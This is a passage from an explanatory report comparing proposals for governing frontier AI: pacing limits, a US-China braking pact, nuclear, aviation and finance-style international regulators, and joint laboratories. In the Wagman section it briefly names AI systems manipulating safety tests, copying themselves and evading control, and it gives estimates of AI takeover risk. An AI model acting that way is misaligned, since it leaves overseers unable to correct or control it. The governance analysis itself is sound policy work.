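Instead of dividing compute, the government could restrict which models companies use to do AI research. It could, for example, allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This works like Amodei's waiting period, but is about three times as long as the upper end of his proposal and almost 20 times as long as the wait Anthropic has adopted. The rule would slow AI progress a great deal if models were improving very quickly, but would have little effect if AI turned out to be bad at research, so even people who doubt recursive self-improvement might accept it.

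The proposal's preferred option is a limit on risk itself, though this is also considered the hardest option to run well. Independent assessors inside each company would estimate the chance that its work would lead to a permanent loss of human control, and the company would have to keep that chance below, for example, 1% a month. The 1% figure comes from an illustration in which a full-speed race carries a 75% chance of AI takeover, and regulation cuts this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China.

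Even the reduced risk is very high. The proposal contrasts its monthly limit with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, the combined chance of disaster would reach 40% in about 17 months. A slower transition would therefore need a stricter monthly limit to keep the total risk from rising. No established method exists for estimating such risks, and companies would press assessors for low estimates. A hostile government could also use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, which is harder under a rule that gives every company the same compute shares.

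Washington could tighten the limit if China adopted similar rules and loosen it if China sped up, but only if it knew what Chinese companies were doing. All four options rely to some degree on inspectors with access to a company's internal systems, and neither government could easily accept such inspectors from the other.

### Agreeing when to brake

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes a pact in which the two governments would agree on warning signs that AI was approaching a dangerous capability. They would also agree in advance on which kinds of development to slow or pause if those signs appeared before safeguards were ready. Wagman thinks they should not try to negotiate a speed of development at all.

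Her warning signs include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, and sharp progress toward dangerous biological or cyber abilities. She also lists unusual growth in chip use and development methods that make it harder for people to see what a system is doing. The pause would have to begin before a model could copy itself or evade control, because after that it might be too late to intervene.

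This requires less of the two governments than a permanent speed limit would. They could disagree about censorship, surveillance and military AI, as long as both wanted to avoid losing control of a system. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating risky and expensive enough that keeping the agreement is the better choice. She also sees a gap in Amodei's plan, because evaluators inside an American company do nothing to reassure Beijing.

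A rival could see some warning signs more easily than others. A large increase in chip use might be visible from outside, but the share of research that AI performs, or an attempt to cheat on a private test, would usually appear only in a company's own records. The companies and governments that held those records would have a reason not to report a sign, since doing so could trigger a pause. Someone would also have to judge when safeguards had fallen behind. Lawfare's article quotes Anthropic as saying that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it "and who adjudicates". Wagman's pact partly specifies the triggers but leaves negotiators to decide what would lift a pause and who would adjudicate.

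### Whether companies should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry can police itself. Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf notes in a newsletter summary, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale, which went ahead in November.

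Karpf also objects to the comparison with banking. Supervisors inside a bank have influence because the government can impose serious penalties, whereas an invited evaluator can only publish a complaint. Amodei's November proposal partly meets this objection, since he wants Congress to make embedded evaluators compulsory. Until Congress does, Karpf is right about the current arrangement. OpenAI has since narrowed its September promise, which shows how easily a company can revise a voluntary commitment.

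*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". An exemption broad enough to let rivals restrict training could also help them restrict competition. A government could reduce that danger by setting the limits itself, so the companies would not have to negotiate them in private.

A related complaint is regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to keep out competitors. This complaint predates the September essay. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports an August argument in which Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, compared Amodei's ideas to America's motor-vehicle licensing offices. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones. In a post reprinted by the newsletter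 The Code, he cited SB 53, a California law that Anthropic supported, which exempts companies below a $500 million threshold.

The waiting period also weakens the charge, since the delay would most burden whichever company was ahead. But Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That may reassure American investors and officials, but it is a poor offer to Beijing. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will reject any pacing deal that leaves China permanently second.

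### Whether pacing would be slow enough

People who want development to stop think Amodei is offering far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to a point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Six 14-day waits would delay that point by only 84 days.

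By the same arithmetic, the longer wait that Amodei wants in law would add more time. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei thinks would make a large difference. Both totals assume no progress during the waits, but researchers could keep working with older models, so the actual delay may be shorter. Häggström objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors must do the same. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do.

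Amodei answers that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that an authoritarian state might build the technology first and that people would lose its benefits, and he believes that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this last point more than he argues for it. If Amodei is wrong about safety, slower progress would mostly postpone the disaster. His argument about competition is stronger, and competition is also why MIRI wants China bound by the same treaty.

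Competition also limits pacing. China is currently far enough behind that an American company could probably wait 90 days once and stay ahead. If it waited that long with every generation, it could lose its lead after two or three generations unless Chinese developers slowed down too. According to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*, Amodei said in December that even a temporary halt might be worth considering if other major countries joined, but he doubted that such an agreement would last.

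## A global regulator modelled on nuclear, aviation or financial bodies

A slowdown needs someone to inspect the AI companies and someone to decide when a limit applies. The United States and China could each do this at home, but neither would trust the other's claims without checking them, so many proposals give some of the work to an international body.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight jobs that an international AI body could do. Four concern science and technology: supporting safety research, building agreement about risks and opportunities, developing frontier AI, and giving more people access to it. The other four concern rules: setting safety standards, helping governments apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. Licences and audits count as monitoring. The paper calls this second group "rulemaking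 and enforcement", but punishing violators is not a separate job on its list. In most proposals, governments would do that themselves.

The jobs a global regulator would need to do depend on the danger. Common standards would help a government that wants to regulate AI but lacks the experts to write good rules. Ho and colleagues think standards would do nothing to manage rivalry between states, which requires monitoring and perhaps control of chips. Governments find those jobs the hardest to hand over because inspectors might learn their secrets. Building scientific agreement is also hard because there is less research to draw on. The UN's climate panel used 14,000 scientific papers for a recent assessment, but researchers had published relatively little on the risks of advanced AI when Ho and colleagues wrote.

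### How nuclear inspection works

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not use it to make weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to inspections, which the agency calls "safeguards".

A government must first give the IAEA a list of all its nuclear material and facilities, including their designs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. Inspectors then compare each plant's records with the government's reports, measure the material, take samples from the surroundings, and install cameras and tamper-proof seals. Routine inspectors may visit only the points in a plant where they expect nuclear material to pass, according to the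 IAEA's overview of its methods. If the government's explanations are inadequate, the agency can carry out a special inspection.

These rules mostly help inspectors check what a state has declared. Inspectors need an extra agreement, called an Additional Protocol, to look for anything undeclared. It gives them access to uranium mines, waste sites and every building on a nuclear site, usually on 24 hours' notice. Inspectors already at a site may need to give only two hours' notice.

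Nuclear inspectors have decades of practice and wide access, but showing that a country is hiding nothing is still slow work. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and made more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 locations. It concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of the 137 states with both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. For another 61, it could confirm this only for declared material because it was still looking into possible hidden activity, according to an agency report reprinted in Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025).

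Under the IAEA's founding Statute, inspectors report a breach to the director general, who passes the report to a board of 35 governments. The board tells the state to fix the problem and reports the breach to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still does not comply, the board can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for equipment back, and the members can suspend a persistent violator's rights. Only the Security Council can order heavier penalties such as sanctions.

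The IAEA had found six cases of non-compliance by 2022, according to VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna. Its board can be slow to refer cases to the UN Security Council. It reported Iran in September 2026, 15 months after finding it in breach. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, adds that the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China can veto any measure.

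The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the United States and China, accept inspections only under voluntary agreements. The Arms Control Association notes that these agreements cover civilian material and sites. An AI agency with the same rules could inspect Brazil or Germany thoroughly, but in the United States and China it could inspect only what those governments chose to show it.

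### OpenAI's version

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who then led OpenAI, proposed an equivalent agency for superintelligence in *Governance of superintelligence*. The agency would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits and test whether companies met safety standards. It could also limit how widely a company deployed a model and set security requirements for it. Tracking chips and electricity would help the agency find these projects.

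Companies would first adopt parts of this voluntarily, and individual countries would later make those parts mandatory. The embedded evaluators that OpenAI and Anthropic promised in 2026 are a version of that first step. The three men also raised the idea of an agreed limit on how much frontier AI could improve each year, three years before the industry began talking about pacing.

In theory, the agency OpenAI proposed would be stronger than the IAEA, which reports violations but cannot tell a country how many reactors to run. But OpenAI did not explain who would act if a company or government ignored the agency's orders. OpenAI also did not say who would sit on the agency's board or how they would vote, which rival governments would ask about first.

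Altman later described a narrower version. CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, quotes him as saying that "maybe five" computing clusters in the world would have to accept the equivalent of international weapons inspectors. Inspecting so few clusters would be quite manageable, but it would miss a good deal, since a cluster far too small to rank in the top five could still train Kimi K2 Thinking in two months with 2,000 H100s.

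### Why software is harder to track than uranium

Nuclear inspectors rely on accounting. A bomb needs a certain amount of highly enriched uranium, so inspectors can investigate if a plant is missing several kilograms. Counting files would not reveal the theft of an AI model's weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place.

AI chips are a better match for uranium because inspectors can count them. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks the comparison is stronger than many people believe. But in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, he also observes that almost nobody doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran and "bombs are still falling". Inspectors also learn less from chips than from uranium. They can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and uranium enriched to close to 90% is suitable for weapons. But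 the same chips can train a medical model one week and a dangerous general-purpose model the next.

Uranium has few uses and fairly few organisations handle it, whereas billions of people use AI. Ho and colleagues note that models at the frontier a year earlier may already be widely available. An agency could ignore most AI models and users by overseeing only the largest training runs. But as training became more efficient, it would have to oversee more projects to contain the same danger.

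Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, conclude that AI and nuclear technology are too different for the nuclear model to work well. Their objection holds against copying the whole system, but it applies less to an agency that tracks only chips and large data centres. Such an agency could, however, do little about a dangerous model that someone had already released.

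In return, the IAEA helps its members use nuclear technology for electricity, medicine and research, on condition that they do not use this help for military purposes. An AI agency could similarly offer access to powerful models. Ho and colleagues warn that this might spread dangerous abilities, because it is hard to share a general-purpose system for peaceful uses alone.

Inspectors could spread those abilities too. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) report in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn technological secrets. They give the example of a company that discovers how to train a model with a tenth of the compute. An inspector who understood the method might be able to explain it to a rival in a single conversation.

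After the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA began to use intelligence that governments had collected on each other. To protect it, the agency made staff sign confidentiality agreements, let only a few of them see the material, and allowed governments to brief the director general in private. Trager and colleagues think similar rules would help an AI agency, but they expect leading states to withhold some information anyway.

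### Auditing countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues would avoid much of this problem by having the international body inspect governments. Their model is based partly on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for air safety. ICAO audits how well each government supervises its own airlines and airports, but it does not ground planes. Each country decides which foreign airlines to let in, and the US aviation authority can bar airlines based in a country that fails to meet ICAO's standards.

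Their proposed International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries that both adopted and enforced them. National regulators would do the inspecting, so a company's secrets would usually stay at home. One version of the standards would require a country to license three things:

- the training and release of models that use more than about 10^24 FLOP
- companies that train models above some level of compute
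- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips

MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit most training above 10^24 FLOP. Trager and colleagues would allow training above the same threshold with a licence, though they expect regulators to change the threshold as training becomes more efficient.

Suppose a small country called Velland has one promising AI company and a data centre with 5,000 imported chips. Its parliament passes a licensing law, but the government has few AI experts, so it asks the international body to monitor the company and keeps the power to impose fines. Auditors read the law and check that it works in practice. They might ask, for instance, whether the data centre turns away customers without a licence. Velland passes and receives a certificate, which lets its company sell AI products in other member countries and buy more chips.

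Two years later the company trains a larger model without a licence. The monitors report this, but the government is proud of the model and does nothing. The international body withdraws Velland's certificate. It cannot fine anyone or shut down the data centre, but the other members, under their own laws, stop importing products that depend on Velland's AI. Their chip suppliers stop deliveries as well. Velland's government soon fines the company, brings the model under licence and applies for a new certificate.

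Members would find it quite hard to avoid imposing the penalty if they had to write these trade bans into law to keep their own certificates. Punishing a country usually takes political effort, and each government would rather leave it to others. Under this rule the ban would be automatic, and a government would have to make an effort to stop it. Trager and colleagues cite research finding that treaties with trade or financial penalties are the most likely to achieve their aims. They also accept that if an important market left, other members might follow and the system could weaken or collapse.

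A trade ban would work less well if Velland were China. China makes some of its own chips, has a huge domestic market and exports goods to almost every country. Other countries would hurt their own economies by banning every product whose supply chain included Chinese AI. They would have similar trouble cutting off the United States, which has most of the world's compute. The threat of losing trade might persuade dozens of smaller countries to regulate AI, which would be worthwhile, but the two leading countries would have to join voluntarily.

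Software also crosses borders more easily than aircraft do. An airliner has to land at an airport, where officials can stop it. Anyone can download a model's weights from an uncertified country, and a customs officer inspecting an imported pump cannot tell whether engineers used that model to design it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and say export controls would have to adapt.

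They also limit their proposal to civilian AI, because they expect military agreements to take longer. A government that disliked the rules could escape them by putting its best AI company under military control. This is a serious gap if the main worry is an arms race.

Auditors would also need a way to compare very different national laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all the governments it surveyed covered the same four functions in similar terms, but they disagreed about which models the rules should cover. Seventeen defined general-purpose AI, but only the European Union and South Korea combined their definitions with a numerical threshold. Singapore's definition depended on the kind of content a model produced. An auditor might therefore find that two countries had equally strict regulators but only one covered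 a particular model.

Trager and colleagues point to aviation's record as grounds for optimism. Civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944, the year governments agreed to create ICAO, and 23 in 2019, though passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. ICAO probably deserves some of the credit, but so do better aircraft, engines and radar. Governments also had little reason to compete by making air travel more dangerous. Trager and colleagues concede that the leading powers' interests differ more over AI than over aviation.

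### Peer review and blacklists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989 to fight money laundering, works without a treaty and has no inspectors who can enter a bank by force. It publishes 40 recommendations, and its members send experts to review how well other countries follow them. The reviewers examine a country's laws and judge their results against 11 desired outcomes. All the members then discuss and adopt the report, as they did for Canada and Türkiye in June 2026 (FATF, 2026).

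FATF may put a country with serious weaknesses on its "grey list", as it is commonly known. According to FATF's *grey list* (2026), countries on it have promised to fix their problems by agreed deadlines and accept closer monitoring in the meantime. Algeria and Namibia left the list in June after successful visits by reviewers. Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco followed in October.

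The blacklist has harsher consequences. *International cooperation* (2026), from Finland's financial regulator FIN-FSA, lists three countries on it as of October 2026. FATF asks governments to apply extra checks to business with Myanmar, and to go further against Iran and North Korea. It asks them to make their own banks end relationships with North Korean banks, and to close any North Korean bank branches in their countries. FATF does not ask for extra checks on grey-listed countries, and it discourages banks from cutting off whole groups of customers. But publishing the grey list can still penalise a country, because banks may become more cautious after reading it.

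A few governments could set up something similar for AI quite quickly. Experts from each country would review the other countries' AI regulators and publish a list of countries that fell short. Chip suppliers and cloud companies would then have a reason to look more closely at customers in those countries. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that an International AI Agency could do a related job by harmonising and monitoring national rules.

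Peer review would probably be too slow to manage a race. According to Trager and colleagues, the share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. That is impressive, but it took ten years, and China's best released models are only months behind America's. These figures also measure only compliance with the rules. Trager and colleagues note that the amount of money criminals still launder is hard to measure.

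FATF's lists also have power because banks need other banks to move money across borders, whereas a company that already has enough chips can train a model without a foreign partner. Even in finance, a determined government can resist for years. Iran has still not completed most of the plan it agreed with FATF in 2016.

### Who has backed an agency, and who has not

The idea of an "IAEA for AI" was popular in 2023. Afina and Lewis name Altman and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, among its supporters. Altman said he had found "almost universal support" for international inspections among the heads of state he met on a world tour. This is his own account of private conversations, and support expressed in them does not bind any government.

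In September 2024, a UN advisory body on AI did not recommend creating an international AI agency at that stage, though it had considered one. It instead proposed a scientific panel, regular talks between governments and a small UN office, and said that states might need a stronger institution if the risks became more acute.

Some experts continued to push for a global regulator. In a press release carried by EIN Presswire (2025), Mark Robinson, a science diplomacy adviser at Oxford, argued that the IAEA shows how rivals can still work together. But Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. He repeated the point at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. At the same summit, however, Altman, who heads one of America's leading AI companies,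 said the world might need something like the IAEA for AI.

### Could the regulator become the danger?

Large companies could capture even a powerful AI regulator, since they know more about frontier AI than its officials do. Trager and colleagues call industry capture an "ever-present concern" in bodies that set standards. People from the industry also helped to design some of the proposals, as two of Trager's co-authors worked at Microsoft and several of Ho's worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI. These co-authors may well have good ideas, but governments should be careful about letting companies that would later hold licences write the rules.

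A powerful government might also capture the agency, or its officials might gradually extend their own power. If every developer needed a licence and the agency defined a "safe" model partly by the political opinions the model expressed, the agency could decide which views the world's most widely used AI systems expressed and reward companies that agreed with it. If the regulator covered every country, companies could not avoid its rules by moving abroad, as they can with a national law.

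The risks could be greater if the agency could also switch chips off remotely. Once armies, hospitals and banks depended on AI, whoever controlled the switch could threaten any government, so a coup inside the agency might be more dangerous than a coup in most countries.

Supporters reply that power may concentrate anyway, in whichever company or government builds superintelligence first. This is a good reason to consider a regulator, but how safe that regulator would be depends largely on what it controls. The IAEA would be of little use to a tyrant because it has no nuclear weapons. Similarly, an AI inspectorate with no frontier models or off-switches would be fairly hard for a tyrant to exploit, though it could still leak secrets or favour one side. An agency that also built AI, as some plans for a joint laboratory propose, would be much more dangerous in the wrong hands.

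#### A narrow mandate

OpenAI wanted its proposed agency to deal only with existential risk and leave other questions, including what an AI is allowed to say, to individual countries. The proposal would also have exempted models below a high threshold. These limits would give the agency fewer excuses to interfere, but existential risk is hard to separate from other questions. If officials decided that a highly persuasive AI could help someone seize power, they would have a reason to regulate what it said.

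International bodies also tend to take on new tasks. FATF began by targeting the laundering of drug money, added terrorist financing in 2001 and later took on the financing of weapons of mass destruction. Its members had sensible reasons for each change. The members of an AI agency could likewise add to its powers as new dangers arose.

#### Split powers

In nuclear inspection, the IAEA finds breaches and the Security Council can punish them. Trager and colleagues would divide the work further for AI, so no single official could both find a company guilty and shut it down. National regulators would monitor companies, an international body would audit the regulators, and individual countries would restrict trade.

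The drawback is delay, and sometimes inaction. Fifteen months passed between the IAEA's finding on Iran and the referral to the Security Council, which is longer than most estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI. Automatic trade bans would be faster but would leave less time to correct a mistaken or politically motivated finding.

#### Voting rules

Trager and colleagues suggest three ways to keep powerful states involved: permanent board seats, weighted votes or decisions by consensus. The IAEA reserves board seats for the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. A similar rule for AI would include the United States and China, but the other eight seats would be harder to fill because few countries train frontier models.

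Under weighted voting, countries would argue over the weights. Allocating votes by computing power would give the United States outright control of the agency, while allocating them by population would give India and China the most votes.

The IAEA's board decides most questions by simple majority. Russia and China voted against the resolution on Iran and lost 23 to three, with eight abstentions. They could accept the defeat partly because each still had a veto in the Security Council. Neither the United States nor China would likely let a similar majority close its data centres. Requiring consensus would reassure both, but it would also let each block action against itself, as in MIRI's draft.

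Another option is to let a minority of members, perhaps 30%, order a halt. On a board of 35, eleven governments could then stop a dangerous project even if the agency's leaders supported it, but they could also stop a safe one that threatened their industries. The rule would protect against a reckless agency but do little about an overly restrictive one.

#### Expiry dates

An agency whose powers ended after, say, ten years would need its members' approval to continue. Two of these models suggest that such deadlines may not last. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. FATF also worked under fixed terms until 2019, when its members made its mandate open-ended. Members made both decisions, not an agency trying to keep its power, but the decisions suggest that governments get used to an institution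 and may stop asking whether they still need it.

A deadline could also make the agreement less stable. If renewal required everyone's consent, the United States or China could demand concessions by threatening to let the agency expire. Companies could also have chips, data and plans ready to start a large training run the day after it expired. The IAEA's Statute has no expiry date, but any member has been able to withdraw by written notice since the agency's first five years ended. This protects a country from an abusive agency, but the same rule in an AI treaty would also let a country planning a breakout begin by withdrawing legally.

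## A single international laboratory

A global regulator would check the work of companies and countries that go on building AI separately. Some people would rather have governments build the most advanced AI together, so that countries didn't have to race each other for it. People use the name "CERN for AI" for two quite different proposals. The weaker one is a government-funded research centre that is shared between countries and works alongside private companies. The stronger one is a multinational laboratory that builds the most capable systems, while governments forbid everyone else from building them.

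### A research centre like CERN

European governments set up CERN, a particle physics laboratory in Geneva, after the Second World War. Its members share machines that few of them could afford alone, and physicists everywhere can use the results. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed an AI version at a summit in Geneva in 2017. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, it is still unclear whether such a body would train frontier models, build socially useful applications or do basic research on safety.

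Most government interest has come from Europe. In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does, according to CFG's *Why EU’s AI development needs a CERN moment*. CFG, a think tank also known as ICFG, suggested a budget of €35 billion and a core mission of making AI trustworthy. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Irgens and Hoos complain that the Commission has since used CERN's name for much smaller projects. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that they want one large centre that would restore Europe's "technological sovereignty". Such a centre might be good for Europe, but it would add a competitor to the AI race.

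A centre that worked only on safety would be easier to agree on because governments would not have to accept limits or inspectors, but companies could ignore its advice. A forum post, *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, argues that weak versions would do little for safety and that strong ones are probably unrealistic, so governments should agree on red lines first and then create an inspectorate. The post assumes that enforcement and political will are scarcer than research. If MIRI is right that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, the research matters too, though a safety centre could do little of it without access to the companies' newest models.

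### A laboratory with a monopoly

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) describes the stronger version. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most or all of the mental work that people do. The consortium would be the only body allowed to train models above 10^24 FLOP, the limit that MIRI later put in its draft treaty. Member states would make cloud-computing companies block larger training runs, keep a directory of AI chips, and refuse to sell chips or chip-making equipment to countries that stayed out.

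Hausenloy and colleagues say this would need no new monitoring within each country, since cloud companies already record how much computing their customers use. But Google, for example, trains frontier models in its own data centres, so it would be policing itself.

The laboratory would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, then among the best in the world, and redesign them until researchers could prove them safe. It would build slightly more capable models only after that. If the proof failed, work would stop until someone had a better idea. A companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), proposes that the consortium also prevent illegal AI development elsewhere.

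Staff would work under conditions more like those of a nuclear weapons programme than those at CERN. The laboratory would keep its computers off the internet and divide its scientists into groups that each knew only part of the work. It would check their backgrounds, monitor their private lives and bar them from similar jobs after they left. Anyone who leaked secrets could go to prison. The laboratory would be in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China.

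In return, every member would share the benefits. The laboratory would first build specialised systems for problems such as finding new medicines. All members could have the discoveries, since they cost almost nothing to copy. Profits from more general systems would come later. Any country could join, but only a small, vetted group would see the most sensitive research, so most governments would give up frontier AI in exchange for products and greater safety.

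Hausenloy and colleagues do not address how members would vote or divide the profits, or whether governments would ever agree to the ban. Exempting the laboratory is also awkward, because an international team could lose control of a superintelligence just as a company could. The consortium is safer only if it would stop when it lacked a proof.

### The Intelsat model

The philosopher William MacAskill sets out voting and funding arrangements in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note he calls tentative. He draws on the example of Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

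The United States could have built that network alone. It chose to work with partners mainly to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar. In 1964, the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement, only two years after Congress passed the necessary law. Members invested money and received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the inventions.

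Votes depended on use, which gave the United States 60.1% at first and guaranteed it at least 50.5%. Important decisions needed a further 12.5% from other members, so the United States needed support from some Europeans. For budgets, launches and certain other matters, the further share required fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them. The network covered the world by 1969. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40%.

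MacAskill would start with nine founders: the Five Eyes countries, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. He leaves out Taiwan to improve the chance that China will join later. Shares in the project would carry votes for member countries but not for companies.

| Shareholder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders | 15% |
| All countries that keep the basic rules | 10% |
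| Other countries and companies that buy in | 23% |

The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as which values to train into the AI or when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders. The United States could block any of these by itself. The founders would together hold 67% of the votes, just enough to reach two-thirds without anyone else, so China could not stop them even if it bought every share on offer.

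Private companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic would build the models under contract, with training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they could otherwise do. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but he thinks a large lead would be worth it because the project could then slow down at dangerous moments. Members would need approval to train anything above 10^27 FLOP outside the project, which is a thousand times the consortium's limit.

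Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States. To stop the Americans from seizing the project, every founding government would have a switch to turn off the data centres. The project would also encrypt each model's weights and give every founder a piece, so nobody could use them without the cooperation of two-thirds of the founders. MacAskill adds "if technically feasible", and the whole protection depends on that condition.

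Intelsat shows that the United States will sometimes share a valuable technology it could have kept to itself, but it is a weaker precedent for including a rival. American officials kept the negotiations out of the United Nations partly because they feared Moscow would delay them. The Soviet Union launched its own network in 1971, but it stayed small. A Chinese AI project outside the agreement would be a much more serious competitor.

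### The American plan of 1946

The United States once offered to put nuclear technology under international ownership, and the Soviet Union refused. In March 1946, when only the Americans had atomic bombs, consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* for the State Department. They concluded that a ban on the bomb would not give enough security, even with inspectors.

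They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium. It would run every dangerous plant itself and do its own research on explosives, so that its staff could recognise misuse. Countries could still build power stations under licence. The Authority would spread its plants around the world, so that no country would gain a great advantage if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil.

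Ownership would also make cheating easier to recognise. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented a revised plan to the United Nations that June, explained in *The Baruch Plan* (1946) that if only the Authority could lawfully do dangerous work, anyone else doing it would be an unambiguous warning. The same reasoning favours a single AI laboratory, because inspectors who found a huge undeclared training run could recognise a violation without working out what the model was for.

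The two sides could not agree on who should make concessions first. Under the American plan, the Authority would first survey and take control of raw materials. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile only once the controls and punishments were working. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reassured American readers that if the plan broke down during the transition, the plants and bombs would still be in the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could learn where the Soviet uranium was and then withdraw.

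Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, made much the same complaint. He said the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its science and American ignorance of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both at once. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with countries destroying all atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect. The Americans would then have disarmed before anyone could be sure that Moscow was not secretly building a bomb.

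In public, the argument was mostly about the veto. Oppenheimer's group had said nothing about punishment, but Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" and insisted that no country should be able to veto it in the Security Council. Moscow refused to give up its veto. Zaidi and Dafoe think the dispute mattered little, since other countries could still go to war with a violator whatever the Council decided.

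In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from taking effect.

Stalin probably never meant to accept the Baruch Plan. He had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, as the historian David Holloway explains in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. His foreign minister condemned the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. Soviet officials also had reason to fear that inspectors would find targets for an American attack and that Washington would dominate the Authority. Forty years later Gromyko said that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb and "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons."

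Gromyko had a point. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by the middle of 1946 American officials had lost whatever hope they had of an agreement and were negotiating for propaganda. Many expected the United States to stay ahead for years, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The talks failed for so many reasons that this one case cannot show that a fairer order would also have failed. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that a balanced bargain might have been easier to find if the two countries had been equally strong. China is much closer to the United States in AI than the Soviet Union was in atomic weapons in 1946, which may help.

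MacAskill's plan has a similar problem with the order of its steps, however. China would have to stop its largest training runs at the start, in return for shares and promises from a project that the United States would largely control.

Even a successful Authority might have lost control of the uranium supply. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, notes that by the 1950s uranium had turned out to be more common than people had thought, so owning the mines no longer looked workable. Governments created the weaker IAEA instead. An AI laboratory whose monopoly rests on scarce compute would face the same problem once training needs less compute, so Hausenloy and colleagues, like MIRI, would keep lowering the compute limit.

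### Theft, mistakes and lost competition

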